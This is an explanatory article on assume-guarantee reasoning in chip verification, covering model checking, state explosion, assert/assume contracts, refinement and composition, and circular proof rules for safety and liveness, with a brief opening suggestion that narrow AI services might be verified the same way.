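# Assume-guarantee reasoning: verifying chips block by block, and whether AI services could be verified the same way

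## Why a whole chip cannot be checked at once

A complete chip has far too many possible states for any tool to explore, so chip designers use assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for proving that a large system behaves correctly by checking its parts one at a time. For each part, an engineer writes a contract stating what the part may assume about the signals it receives and what it must guarantee about the signals it sends. A tool checks each part alone against its contract, and a rule of logic combines the results into a claim about the whole system. An AI system built from many narrow services, each doing one bounded kind of task, at least superficially resembles a chip built from many small circuits, and the method might carry over to it.

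### Registers, clock cycles and blocks

A digital chip stores information in registers, small memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 if they are one bit wide. A clock signal ticks at a steady rate, and every register takes a new value at each tick. Logic gates compute these new values from the old ones and the chip's inputs. The time from one tick to the next is a clock cycle. A complete description of a circuit therefore needs only a list of its inputs and registers, the value of each register after a reset, and the rule that gives each register its next value. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) describe circuits in essentially this form in their account of a competition between verification tools, though they call the registers "latches".

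*Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) gives a small example, a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and starts again. Its three registers, v0, v1 and v2, hold the binary digits of the count, with v0 the lowest. At each tick, v0 flips, v1 flips if v0 was 1, and v2 flips if v0 and v1 were both 1. The state of a circuit is the list of values in all its registers, so the counter has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

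Designers of real chips write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle, and software turns that code into gates. The RTL of a chip is divided into blocks, such as a memory controller or a packet buffer, and one designer or team usually writes each block. A block exchanges data with the rest of the chip through declared input and output signals, which are called its interface.

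### Simulation and model checking

A trace records the signal values in one possible run of a design, cycle by cycle. Engineers usually look for bugs by simulation, which means picking some inputs, running the RTL on them and inspecting the resulting trace. Each simulation covers only one trace. A block that takes in two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs in a single cycle, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. If the block has any memory, the order in which inputs arrive also matters, so there are even more cases to check.

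Model checking covers all the traces of a finite model. The tool starts from the reset state, finds every state that any input could lead to in one cycle, then every state reachable from those in one more cycle, and continues until it finds no new states. For the counter this takes eight steps. If a reachable state breaks the property under test, the tool returns a counterexample, a trace that an engineer can replay to see the failure. *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*, a guide from the verification tool maker YosysHQ, explains that in simulation a property monitors whatever test inputs somebody chose, while in a formal proof the inputs range over all possible values.

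Even a successful proof covers only the RTL model, so it does not rule out manufacturing faults in the silicon. It also covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

### Safety and liveness

Properties come in two basic kinds, and the difference greatly affects what one can safely conclude from separate proofs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

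A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. Formally, if an infinite trace σ violates P, then some finite opening stretch of σ is already beyond repair, whatever comes after it:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. A hardware example comes from AXI-Stream, an interface standard from the chip designer Arm. The sender raises a signal called TVALID to offer data, and the receiver raises TREADY to accept it. Once TVALID is up, it must stay up until the receiver accepts. So if TVALID is 1 and TREADY is 0 in one cycle, TVALID must be 1 in the next. Two cycles of a trace are enough to show a violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

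A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. Here no finite stretch α is ever beyond repair:

for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

The usual hardware example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource among several blocks. Every request must eventually get a grant. Only an infinite trace can refute this, because after a thousand cycles without a grant, one might still arrive in cycle 1,001. A model checker can still find such a trace in a finite model, since an infinite run through finitely many states has to revisit one of them. The counterexample is a finite lead-in followed by a loop in which the grant never comes.

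Engineers need both kinds of property. An arbiter that never grants a resource is useless, but it passes the safety check that it never grants the resource to two blocks at once. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, people often replace a liveness property with a deadline, which somebody has to choose. For example, "a grant within 16 cycles" is a safety property, because 16 cycles without a grant refute it.

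### The arithmetic of state explosion

Exhaustive search works well on the counter, but it becomes harder when circuits are combined. A system of n components with S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ states can have up to S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ states (Qadeer, 1999, *Algorithms and Methodology for Scalable Model Checking*). Each additional one-bit register doubles this maximum. The number of possible states therefore grows exponentially with the number of components, which is called the state explosion problem.

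Take a toy chip with four blocks, each with 20 one-bit registers. A single block has at most 2^20 states, a little over a million, which is nothing for a computer. The four together have up to

2^20 × 2^20 × 2^20 × 2^20 = 2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

joint states. A tool that visited a billion states a second would need about 38 million years. Many of those combinations may be unreachable, but the tool would have to find out which ones.

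Now suppose that each block can be checked separately, against a small model that stands in for the other three and has only 8 states. Each check then involves at most 2^20 × 8 states, and the four checks together involve

4 × 2^20 × 8 = 2^25 ≈ 34 million

states. At the same speed that takes about a thirtieth of a second. Eighty registers is also a tiny design. One signal-processing chip in Qadeer's dissertation has 64 processors with about 800 state variables each, or roughly 51,000 in total.

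This arithmetic exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because good tools do not visit states one by one. Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as logical formulas. In the toy chip, the formula "the first register holds 0" describes 2^79 states, and the tool can compute the successors of the whole set in one operation. Berezin and colleagues reported that tools using binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for such formulas, could verify systems with as many as 10^120 states, about what 400 one-bit registers can produce. But the diagrams can themselves grow exponentially, and then the advantage is lost. A year later Qadeer put the limit for exhaustive exploration at about 50 to 100 one-bit state variables. Presumably the 400-register figure is a best case, for designs whose sets of states happen to have short descriptions, and Qadeer's is closer to what an engineer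 could count on.

Those numbers are more than 25 years old and tools have improved since, but the problem remains. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results for tools from 11 teams, which had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory for each problem. Of the 594 problems that describe circuits bit by bit, 86 went unsolved. Of the 640 that keep multi-bit numbers and memories whole, 171 went unsolved. The organisers had first removed the problems in the main safety sets that every entrant could solve within ten seconds, so these fractions are not failure rates for ordinary blocks, but they show that hard cases are still easy to find, even when each has only one property to check.

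Engineers mostly do not try to check a whole chip at once. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues draw on experience at NVIDIA and other companies and call it impractical to verify system-level properties on the entire chip. Teaching slides from Santa Clara University also describe formal analysis as effective for a block but not for a full chip.

The saving from 2^80 to 2^25 depends on the 8-state model being good enough, and sometimes a very small model is. Berezin and colleagues describe a processor controller with one unit that fetches instructions and another that executes them. To check the fetching unit, they replaced the executing unit with a reduced version that kept only its behaviour at the interface. The combined model had 196 reachable states. The executing unit handles many different instructions, but their memory accesses fall into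 a few basic patterns, and only those patterns affect the fetching unit. This reduction would not have been possible if the fetching unit's correct operation had depended on every detail of every instruction.

### Assert, assume and black-boxing

Chip engineers commonly write properties as SystemVerilog assertions, a part of the SystemVerilog design language that can express claims about sequences of clock cycles. The same property can be used in two ways. With the keyword `assert`, the tool must prove the property or return a counterexample. With `assume`, the tool considers only inputs that satisfy the property and does not check that it is true.

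Agarwal and colleagues show both roles in a simplified version of a real design. Block A sends packets to block B, which holds them in a queue with room for eight. A sets a signal `push` to 1 when it sends a packet, and B sets `pop` to 1 when it takes one out of the queue. A small monitor attached to the interface counts the packets in the queue with a counter `ctr`, adding `push` and subtracting `pop` in every cycle. Two safety properties describe correct traffic: A must never send a packet when the queue is full, and B must never report taking one when it is empty.

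| Property | When checking A | When checking B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overflow: `ctr + push <= 8` | assert | assume |
| No underflow: `pop <= ctr` | assume | assert |

*Design of SystemVerilog Assertion IP*, a Design & Reuse trade article, says it is essential that reusable checking code can work in both roles, one on each side of an interface.

When the tool checks A, it black-boxes B, meaning it removes B's logic from the proof. With no circuit driving it, the signal `pop` becomes a free input that may be 0 or 1 in any cycle, as long as it obeys the assumption. If each packet is 64 bits wide, this removes 512 one-bit registers from B's queue alone. Only the monitor's four-bit counter and one inequality remain to represent B.

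Black-boxing makes the proof cover more behaviour than the real chip has. The actual block B might pop a packet only every third cycle, but the tool also tries every other pattern the assumption allows. A successful proof therefore covers the real B, provided that B satisfies the assumption. However, a counterexample may be a false alarm, in which the free signal does something the real B never would. According to the instructions in the Open Secura hardware repository, a counterexample may come from a bug in the RTL or from a missing assumption on an input.

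The opposite mistake, an assumption that rules out something the neighbouring block really does, is more dangerous. It hides every bug that behaviour would trigger, and the tool still reports a clean proof. YosysHQ describes writing assumptions as one of the most error-prone tasks in formal verification. Engelhardt points out in *Assertion Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development* that simulators also evaluate `assume` statements and report any violation. This gives some protection, but only on the traces that someone simulates.

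Checking blocks separately would be impractical if the assumptions had to describe neighbouring blocks in detail. Interfaces are the natural places to divide a chip because the descriptions needed there tend to be short. Two designers who work on adjacent blocks have to agree on how the signals between them behave, and neither wants to study the other's internals. Agarwal and colleagues note that these agreements are often not explicit, but that a well-designed hardware interface is likely to obey some fairly simple ones. Writing them as properties also forces the designers to make precise what they may only have half agreed on. Dividing the chip at interfaces also tends to save a lot of computation. Berezin and colleagues observe that state explosion is usually worst for components that are loosely connected and share few variables, where many combinations of internal states are possible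 and very little of that detail crosses the interface.

Suppose both checks on the packet queue succeed. The engineer has now proved that A never overfills the queue if B never pops an empty one, and that B never pops an empty queue if A never overfills it. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, and nobody has run a tool on A and B together. The engineer still needs to know when separate proofs like these establish a result about the whole chip.

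## Contracts and the basic proof rule

The packet queue is an awkward first example because its two blocks rely on each other. Separate proofs are much easier to combine when only one block relies on the other. The rule for that case takes three lines, and most of the theory of contracts builds on it.

### From preconditions to contracts

The idea began with programs that start, compute something and stop. A programmer can describe such a program with a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which then holds when it stops. If one program's postcondition implies the next program's precondition, the proofs for the two programs combine into a proof about running the programs in sequence. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) starts from this case.

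A precondition is too weak for a component that runs alongside others, because the others can behave incorrectly at any time. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register that one component writes while another reads it. Unless both follow a protocol, the reader may read an arbitrary value that was never written. A precondition cannot express that protocol because it constrains only the starting state.

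Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a proof rule in 1981 for processes that communicate by sending messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) joins small buffers end to end to build larger ones, and derives the behaviour of the whole from the specifications of the parts. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) deals mainly with programs that share memory. It adds two conditions to each program's specification. A rely-condition describes the interference that the programmer may assume, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program may cause.

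Jones wanted this because earlier methods proved the components of a finished program separately and only then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. That last check could reveal a wrong assumption after people had built on it. With the interference written into the specifications, each team could work from the specifications alone. Jones admitted that he had so far shown the method to work only on a narrow class of problems, and that it could not yet handle deadlock.

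Amir Pnueli put the idea into temporal logic in the mid-1980s. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), built a model checker that could carry out his style of proof and tried it on the controller of a simple processor. Abadi and Lamport worked out the general theory, including the harder case in which components rely on each other, in their 1993 paper and in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995).

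### The rule and why it is sound

Pnueli's formulas are triples:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

Here M is a component, and A and P are properties. The triple is true if, whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. If M needs nothing from its surroundings, A is "true", which every trace satisfies.

The basic rule combines two triples into a third:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩

⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

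where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system that results from connecting the two components. So M₁ delivers P wherever A holds, M₂ makes A hold wherever it is used, and the two together deliver P with no assumption left over.

The proof is short if one treats a component as the set of traces it allows, with the signals it does not touch left free. A trace of the connected system has to be possible for both components, so M₁ ∥ M₂ is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂. (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, define composition in exactly this way.) The two premises then become M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P and M₂ ⊆ A, and therefore

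M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P

This argument works for both safety and liveness properties. But P has to be a claim about every trace, because connecting M₂ to M₁ can remove traces. A claim that something remains possible may be true of M₁ alone and false of the system. For example, a buffer with unconstrained input can always fill up, but the same buffer behind a slow producer may never do so. Grumberg and Long therefore excluded such claims from their logic, including one form of the claim that a system never deadlocks.

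### A buffer that drains every fourth cycle

Take a buffer with room for eight entries. It removes one entry in cycles 4, 8, 12 and so on, unless it is empty, and a producer can push at most one entry into it per cycle. The buffer overflows if the producer pushes when eight entries are already there. (This counts as an overflow even if the buffer removes an entry in the same cycle.)

With no assumption about the producer, the buffer obviously fails. If the producer pushes in every cycle, the buffer gains three entries every four cycles and overflows in cycle 11. So the engineer adds an assumption R, that the producer pushes at most once in any four consecutive cycles:

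push(t) + push(t+1) + push(t+2) + push(t+3) ≤ 1, for every t

Now divide time into groups of four cycles, each ending with a cycle in which the buffer can remove an entry. Suppose a group starts with at most one entry in the buffer, as the first group certainly does, since the buffer starts empty. At most one push arrives during the group, so the count never goes above two. If the buffer holds anything when the fourth cycle begins, it removes an entry, and at most one remains. If it is empty at that point, only a push in the fourth cycle itself can leave anything behind, which again means at most one entry. The next group therefore starts in the same condition, and by induction the buffer never overflows. In the notation above, the engineer has proved

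⟨R⟩ buffer ⟨no overflow⟩

A model checker would reach the same answer by search. If it ignores what the entries contain, it needs nine values for the count and four for the position in the drain schedule. A small circuit that stands for R needs another four to record how long the producer must still wait before its next push. The search therefore covers at most 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 states and doesn't include the producer's own logic.

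The engineer still has to discharge R. Say the producer is a sensor interface with a two-bit timer that runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on, and that its logic can set `push` to 1 only when the timer reads 0. Any four consecutive cycles contain exactly one in which the timer reads 0, so the producer pushes at most once in those four. This holds whatever the buffer does:

⟨true⟩ producer ⟨R⟩

The rule now implies that the producer and the buffer together never overflow. The producer may have thousands of registers that decide what to send, but only the timer mattered to the proof.

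Suppose the engineer had made a weaker assumption, that the producer pushes at most once in any two consecutive cycles. In the worst case, it pushes in cycles 1, 3, 5 and so on. Two entries then arrive for each one that leaves, so the buffer gains one entry every four cycles.

| End of cycle | Pushes so far | Removals so far | Entries in the buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
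| 28 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 29 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 31 | 16 | 7 | overflow |

The ninth entry arrives in cycle 31, one cycle before the next removal. A model checker would return this as a counterexample, but the real producer would never generate it because of its timer. The weaker assumption is true of the producer but not strong enough to support the proof.

The original assumption, however, is stricter than the buffer needs. A limit of eight pushes in any 32 consecutive cycles would let the producer send bursts, and the count would still peak at seven. So even this toy example has several assumptions that work, and choosing between them is a separate problem.

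The engineer can also apply the rule more than once. Suppose the producer has no timer and instead uses a signal that the buffer raises every fourth cycle, whether or not it has anything to remove. The producer pushes only in the cycle after that signal. The engineer first proves, without any assumptions, that the buffer raises the signal every fourth cycle. She uses this to prove that the producer pushes at most once in any four cycles, and then uses that limit to prove that the buffer never overflows. Grumberg and Long justify chains of this form. The proof uses the buffer twice, but it is not circular because each step relies only on what has already been proved.

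Abadi and Lamport expected the assumptions in a complicated system to be much simpler than the components they replace, as R is here. But splitting a proof does not always make it easier. Lamport titled a paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, though it includes a section on when splitting a proof is worthwhile.

### Satisfying a contract

A contract packages an assumption and a guarantee as a pair (A, G). A component M satisfies the contract if every one of its traces satisfies

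A ⇒ G

so each trace either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, use this definition, and for claims about every trace it says the same as the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. Surroundings are acceptable if all their traces satisfy A.

The buffer's assumption A is the rate limit R. Its guarantee S is that it never overflows and that it removes at most one entry in any four consecutive cycles. The block that receives the entries can rely on the second part of S. The producer's contract is (true, R).

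The formula A ⇒ G accepts some traces in which the component fails before its environment does. Suppose the buffer corrupts its count and overflows in cycle 10, although the producer has behaved correctly so far, and the producer then breaks the rate limit in cycle 50. A is false over the whole trace, so A ⇒ G is true and the trace passes. No real buffer could be designed to rely on this, because its behavior in cycle 10 can't depend on what the producer does in cycle 50. Abadi and Lamport nevertheless later replaced the formula with a stronger one, in which G must stay true for at least one step longer than A does. The difference is harmless in the one-way rule, where A has been proved for the whole trace, but it becomes important when components rely on each other.

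### Refinement: replacing a block

Blocks change during a project, and nobody wants to redo the proof of the whole chip each time. Refinement is the relation that makes this unnecessary. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

C_new ≤ C_old if A_old ⇒ A_new, and (A_new ⇒ G_new) ⇒ (A_old ⇒ G_old)

The first condition means that any surroundings good enough for the old block are good enough for the new one. Once it holds, the second condition amounts to saying that G_new implies G_old whenever A_old is true. (Some papers give the shorter condition G_new ⇒ G_old. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, do so, but only after rewriting every contract so that G already includes all the traces that break A.)

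Suppose somebody redesigns the buffer and proves that it guarantees S under the looser assumption that the producer pushes at most eight times in any 32 cycles. A producer that pushes at most once in any four cycles pushes at most eight times in 32, so the old assumption implies the new one. Since the guarantee is the same, the new contract refines the old one, and the new buffer can directly replace the old buffer.

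The reason is that the system proof used only one fact about the old buffer, that it satisfies C_old. Every trace of the new buffer satisfies A_new ⇒ G_new, and hence A_old ⇒ G_old. So the new buffer also satisfies C_old, and the rest of the system proof still holds. The engineer only has to check the new buffer against its own contract and compare the two contracts, without rechecking the rest of the chip.

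A better component is not always a refinement. Suppose a new buffer saves power by letting two entries collect and then removing them in consecutive cycles. Under R it never overflows, but it breaks the old contract's promise of at most one removal in any four cycles. If the receiving block needs that much time to process each entry, the second entry of each pair will arrive too soon, so the refinement check correctly fails. The check would have passed if the old contract had promised only that the buffer never overflows, but then nobody could have used that contract to discharge the receiving block's assumption.

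### Composition: from block to chip

The contract of a subsystem follows from the contracts of its parts. For C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂), the composition C₁ ∥ C₂ has

guarantee: (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

The guarantee is just that both parts keep their contracts. The assumption's last two terms, which *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) calls failure terms, describe traces in which a part received what it assumed and still did not deliver. Such traces cannot occur if both parts satisfy their contracts, so including them does no harm. The whole assumption simplifies to the statement that if both parts keep their contracts, then both of their assumptions hold. Whatever the parts already supply to each other drops out, leaving only what the subsystem needs from outside.

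For the producer (true, R) and the buffer (R, S), the formulas give

guarantee: R ∧ (R ⇒ S) = R ∧ S

assumption: R ∨ ¬R ∨ (R ∧ ¬S) = true

The rate limit has disappeared from the assumption, because the producer discharges it.

Contracts can now nest. Suppose the producer and the buffer form a sensor subsystem, and the rest of the chip depends only on how often entries come out. The subsystem's contract can then be "assuming nothing, at most one entry leaves in any four cycles". The composed contract refines this one, since R ∧ S implies it. Incer and colleagues state the general result in their paper on control systems, which is that if M₁ satisfies C₁, M₂ satisfies C₂ and C₁ ∥ C₂ refines C, then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies C. The engineer who works on the whole chip can treat the sensor subsystem as one component, without considering the timer, the eight entries or the `push` signal. The engineer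 composes its contract with those of the other subsystems and checks that the result refines the chip's contract. Any assumptions left in the chip's contract concern the world outside the chip and belong in its datasheet.

Replacement works at every level of this hierarchy because composition preserves refinement: if C₁′ refines C₁, then C₁′ ∥ C₂ refines C₁ ∥ C₂. The algebra paper by Incer and colleagues describes a company that splits its specification into two contracts, builds one part itself and sends the other contract to a supplier. If the composed contracts refine the original specification, the company knows before delivery that the finished parts will work together, provided each satisfies its contract. This is close to what Jones wanted in 1983.

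Software can do some of the algebra. Tools such as OCRA and AGREE check refinements that a designer proposes, while Pacti also computes the contract of a composed system and removes the internal signals from it. Pacti originally handled only contracts that did not involve time, such as sets of linear inequalities. Narter and colleagues extended it to a class of contracts about behaviour over time and tried it on an emergency braking system. They composed a supervisor that commands a speed, a vehicle that follows the command and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle. The computed contract omits the commands passed between them. The procedure sometimes gives up exactness to keep the contract readable for a designer, but it remains sound.

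### Assumptions that nobody discharges

The proof of ⟨R⟩ buffer ⟨no overflow⟩ stays correct however the producer changes. Suppose another team doubles the producer's speed late in the project, so that it pushes every second cycle, and nobody reruns the producer's check. The chip overflows in cycle 31, but the buffer's proof still passes. The buffer hasn't broken its contract either, because A is false in this trace, which makes A ⇒ G true.

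The assumption A places no obligation on anybody. Abadi and Lamport stress this in their 1993 paper, with the example of a keyboard. If a designer assumes that the user never presses two keys at once, the system has to behave properly only for users who press one at a time. The specification cannot stop a user from pressing two. Inside a chip, an assumption becomes an obligation only when it also appears as a guarantee in some other block's contract.

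The composition formula does expose the problem. If R₂ is the limit of one push in any two cycles, the faster producer has the contract (true, R₂), and the composed assumption is R₂ ⇒ R. Many traces violate this assumption, and no environment can prevent the violations because `push` is a signal inside the subsystem that nothing outside can influence. But someone has to do the composition, because checking each block against its own contract does not reveal that two contracts do not fit together.

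The 2024 paper by Incer and colleagues gives an example from control engineering, where designers often leave such assumptions unstated. Their system keeps a pendulum upright with two controllers on separate processors, one planning the motion and the other following the plan. Each controller needs recent data from elsewhere in the system, and communication delays can make that data stale. The system worked when the implementation met the constraints derived from the contract analysis and failed when the researchers violated them.

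### Contradictory assumptions

Worse still is an assumption that nothing could satisfy. Suppose the engineer assumes R and also, perhaps from a file left over from an older design, that the producer pushes at least once in any two consecutive cycles. No producer can do both, and every trace gets stuck by the fourth cycle. The set A of allowed traces is therefore empty, and

M ∩ A = ∅ ⊆ P

for every property P. The tool can now prove that the buffer never overflows. It can equally well prove that the buffer always overflows, or that it has nine entries in every cycle. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. Real cases are harder to spot than this one, because the contradiction may lie between a dozen assumptions that several people wrote, or between an assumption and the logic of the block itself.

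One defence is to ask the tool, before attempting a proof, for a long trace in which the producer pushes and the buffer removes an entry. If it cannot find one, something is wrong with the assumptions. Another is to ask it to prove something plainly false, such as "`push` is always 0". If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are suspect. These tests catch contradictory assumptions but can miss those that exclude only some of the traces that matter.

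In the one-way rule, discharging the assumptions also reveals any contradiction in them. The premise ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ requires every trace of M₂ to satisfy A, so if A is impossible, the premise fails for any M₂ that has at least one trace. A contradiction can go undetected only in assumptions that no block discharges, such as those about the chip's external inputs.

This protection disappears if one simply extends the rule to components that rely on each other. In their 1995 paper, Abadi and Lamport write down the natural premises for two such components, each with its own assumption and guarantee, and observe that all the premises hold trivially if all four formulas are false. The rule would then prove that two ordinary components satisfy "false" when connected.

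## When two blocks rely on each other

The producer in the last example pushed on a fixed schedule, so the engineer could prove its contract without knowing anything about the buffer. A fixed schedule is wasteful because the producer waits even when the buffer is empty. Suppose instead that the producer counts the buffer's free places in a register called `free`. The register starts at 8, goes down by 1 when the producer pushes an entry, and goes up by 1 when the buffer raises `pop`. The producer pushes only when `free` is above 0.

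The buffer still has eight places, but it now removes an entry whenever the next block is ready for one. It records how full it is in a row of nine bits, exactly one of which is 1. The position of the 1 gives the number of entries, from 0 to 8. A push moves the 1 up a position, a pop moves it down, and a push and a pop in the same cycle leave it where it is. The buffer raises `pop` only when the 1 is above the lowest position.

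Each block is now correct only if the other one is. If the buffer raises `pop` while it is empty, `free` goes up to 9, and the producer can send nine entries to a buffer that holds eight. If the producer pushes into a full buffer, the 1 falls off the end of the row. All nine bits are then 0, so the buffer can no longer detect that it is empty and keeps raising `pop` after its last entry has left.

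The interface monitor from the first section, with its four-bit counter `ctr`, expresses the two properties:

O (no overflow): `ctr + push <= 8`

U (no underflow): `pop <= ctr`

A model checker can prove ⟨U⟩ producer ⟨O⟩ and ⟨O⟩ buffer ⟨U⟩. The one-way rule cannot combine these results, because it needs one triple that assumes nothing. The tempting rule is

⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩

⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P₁ ∧ P₂⟩

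and it is invalid. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives about the simplest counterexample possible. Take two components that allow every trace, and let P₁ and P₂ be the same property P. Each check then asks the tool to prove P from P, which it can do, but the connected system also allows every trace, including those that violate P. Yet for the producer and the buffer the conclusion is true, and the reason has to do with time.

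### The first cycle in which anything fails

Suppose that O or U fails in a trace of the connected system, and let t be the first cycle in which either fails.

If O fails in cycle t, U held in every earlier cycle. The monitor's counter therefore never went below zero, and `free` equals 8 − `ctr` when cycle t begins. The producer pushes only if `free` is above 0, that is, if `ctr` is at most 7. So `ctr + push` is at most 8 and O holds in cycle t, which contradicts the assumption that it fails.

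If U fails in cycle t, then O held in every earlier cycle, so the 1 never fell off the end of the row and its position equals `ctr`. The buffer raises `pop` only if that position is above the lowest, so `ctr` is at least 1 and U holds in cycle t, which is a contradiction.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there can be no first failure, and therefore no failure at all. The first cycle after reset has no earlier cycles to make assumptions about, but both properties hold there because the buffer is empty and `free` is 8.

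Each half of this argument uses the other property only in cycles before t. O in cycle 5 depends on U in cycles 1 to 4, U in cycle 4 depends on O in cycles 1 to 3, and so on back to the reset. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) describes the same pattern in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its processors must agree on which of them are members of the group to synchronise their clocks, and they need synchronised clocks to agree on membership. But synchronisation in one round depends on membership in the previous round, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that. Abadi and Lamport state a general principle of this kind for any number of components, and call the reasoning circular.

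The induction needs slightly more than the two triples guarantee. It needs the producer to keep O in cycle t whenever U has held up to then, but a producer can satisfy ⟨U⟩ producer ⟨O⟩ even if it breaks O first, as long as U fails later. Abadi and Lamport's stronger formula rules out such a producer. In the buffer example, the ordinary triple is good enough. After any stretch of trace that obeys U, `pop` can stay at 0 forever, so that U still holds. Any overflow would therefore also appear in some trace that obeys U throughout, and the tool would find it. This argument requires that the surroundings can always go on obeying the assumption, which is easy to get wrong.

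Agarwal and colleagues combine their separate checks in this way. Sometimes the tool cannot finish a proof and shows only that no failure occurs within a certain number of cycles. The combined claim then covers only the smallest number of cycles reached in any of the separate checks. If the tool checks 40 cycles on the producer and 25 on the buffer, the engineer can claim only that the pair runs without failure for 25 cycles.

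### Liveness has no first failure

Rushby gives a two-line example of how circular reasoning fails for liveness properties. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One process waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. Let P₁ be "eventually x = 1" and P₂ be "eventually y = 1". The first process satisfies P₁ if P₂ holds, and the second satisfies P₂ if P₁ holds. But when they run together, both wait forever and neither property holds.

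The earlier argument doesn't work here, because it starts from the first cycle in which P₁ or P₂ fails. Only an infinite trace can violate either property, so there is no such cycle.

Forbidding mutual assumptions about liveness would exclude some real designs. McMillan's 1999 paper *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives the example of a processor with several execution units. An instruction in unit A may need a result from unit B, and at another moment the dependence may run the other way. To prove that A always eventually delivers a result, the engineer has to assume that B does, and vice versa. The circular methods available at the time, including Abadi and Lamport's, covered only safety properties.

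### McMillan's rule

Ken McMillan, at Cadence Berkeley Labs, developed his rule in stages. His 1997 paper, *A compositional rule for hardware design refinement*, showed how to verify each step from an abstract design towards a detailed one separately, using an abstract model as its surroundings. A year later he generalised the rule so that a proof could use several assumptions about the same signal at once. The 1999 version added support for liveness properties.

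It works by attaching each liveness property to a cycle. Let p be the formula "if there is a request now, a grant comes eventually". The full requirement is G p, which means that p is true in every cycle. Whether p is true in cycle 7 depends on what happens afterwards, but in any given infinite trace it is either true or false there. So if G p is false, there is a first cycle in which p is false, even though nobody watching the circuit could tell at that point. Agarwal and colleagues warn that "p is false in cycle n" does not mean that the trace up to cycle n shows a failure.

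The rule uses an operator that McMillan reads as "constrains". The formula q ▷ p is true of a trace if, for every cycle t, p is true in cycle t provided that q was true in all cycles before t. In temporal logic it is

¬(q until ¬p)

which denies that p ever becomes false after an unbroken run of q. There is nothing before the first cycle, so p has to be true there unconditionally. And "true ▷ p" is the same as G p.

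To prove that properties p₁, …, pₖ are true in every cycle of a system S, an engineer proceeds as follows.

1. She arranges the properties in an order that contains no cycles.
2. For each pᵢ, she chooses a set Δᵢ of properties to assume in all cycles before t. Any of the k properties may be in it, including pᵢ itself.
3. She chooses a set Θᵢ of properties to assume in cycle t as well. Each of these must come before pᵢ in the order.
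4. She picks a simplified model Aᵢ of the system, usually the block responsible for pᵢ with other blocks black-boxed, and proves that

Aᵢ satisfies Δᵢ ▷ (Θᵢ ⇒ pᵢ)

where each set stands for the claim that all its members are true. If all k proofs succeed, S satisfies G(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ).

In the counting example, both Θ sets are empty. The producer must satisfy U ▷ O and the buffer must satisfy O ▷ U, which the two halves of the induction established.

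The Θ sets are for signals that respond within a cycle. A register delays a change by one cycle, but logic gates pass it on immediately, so a property of a gate's output may depend on a property of its input in the same cycle. McMillan's *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking* describes how his tool SMV finds the order automatically in most cases and leaves the rest to the user. SMV uses a same-cycle assumption about one signal in a proof about another only when a path without registers leads from the first to the second.

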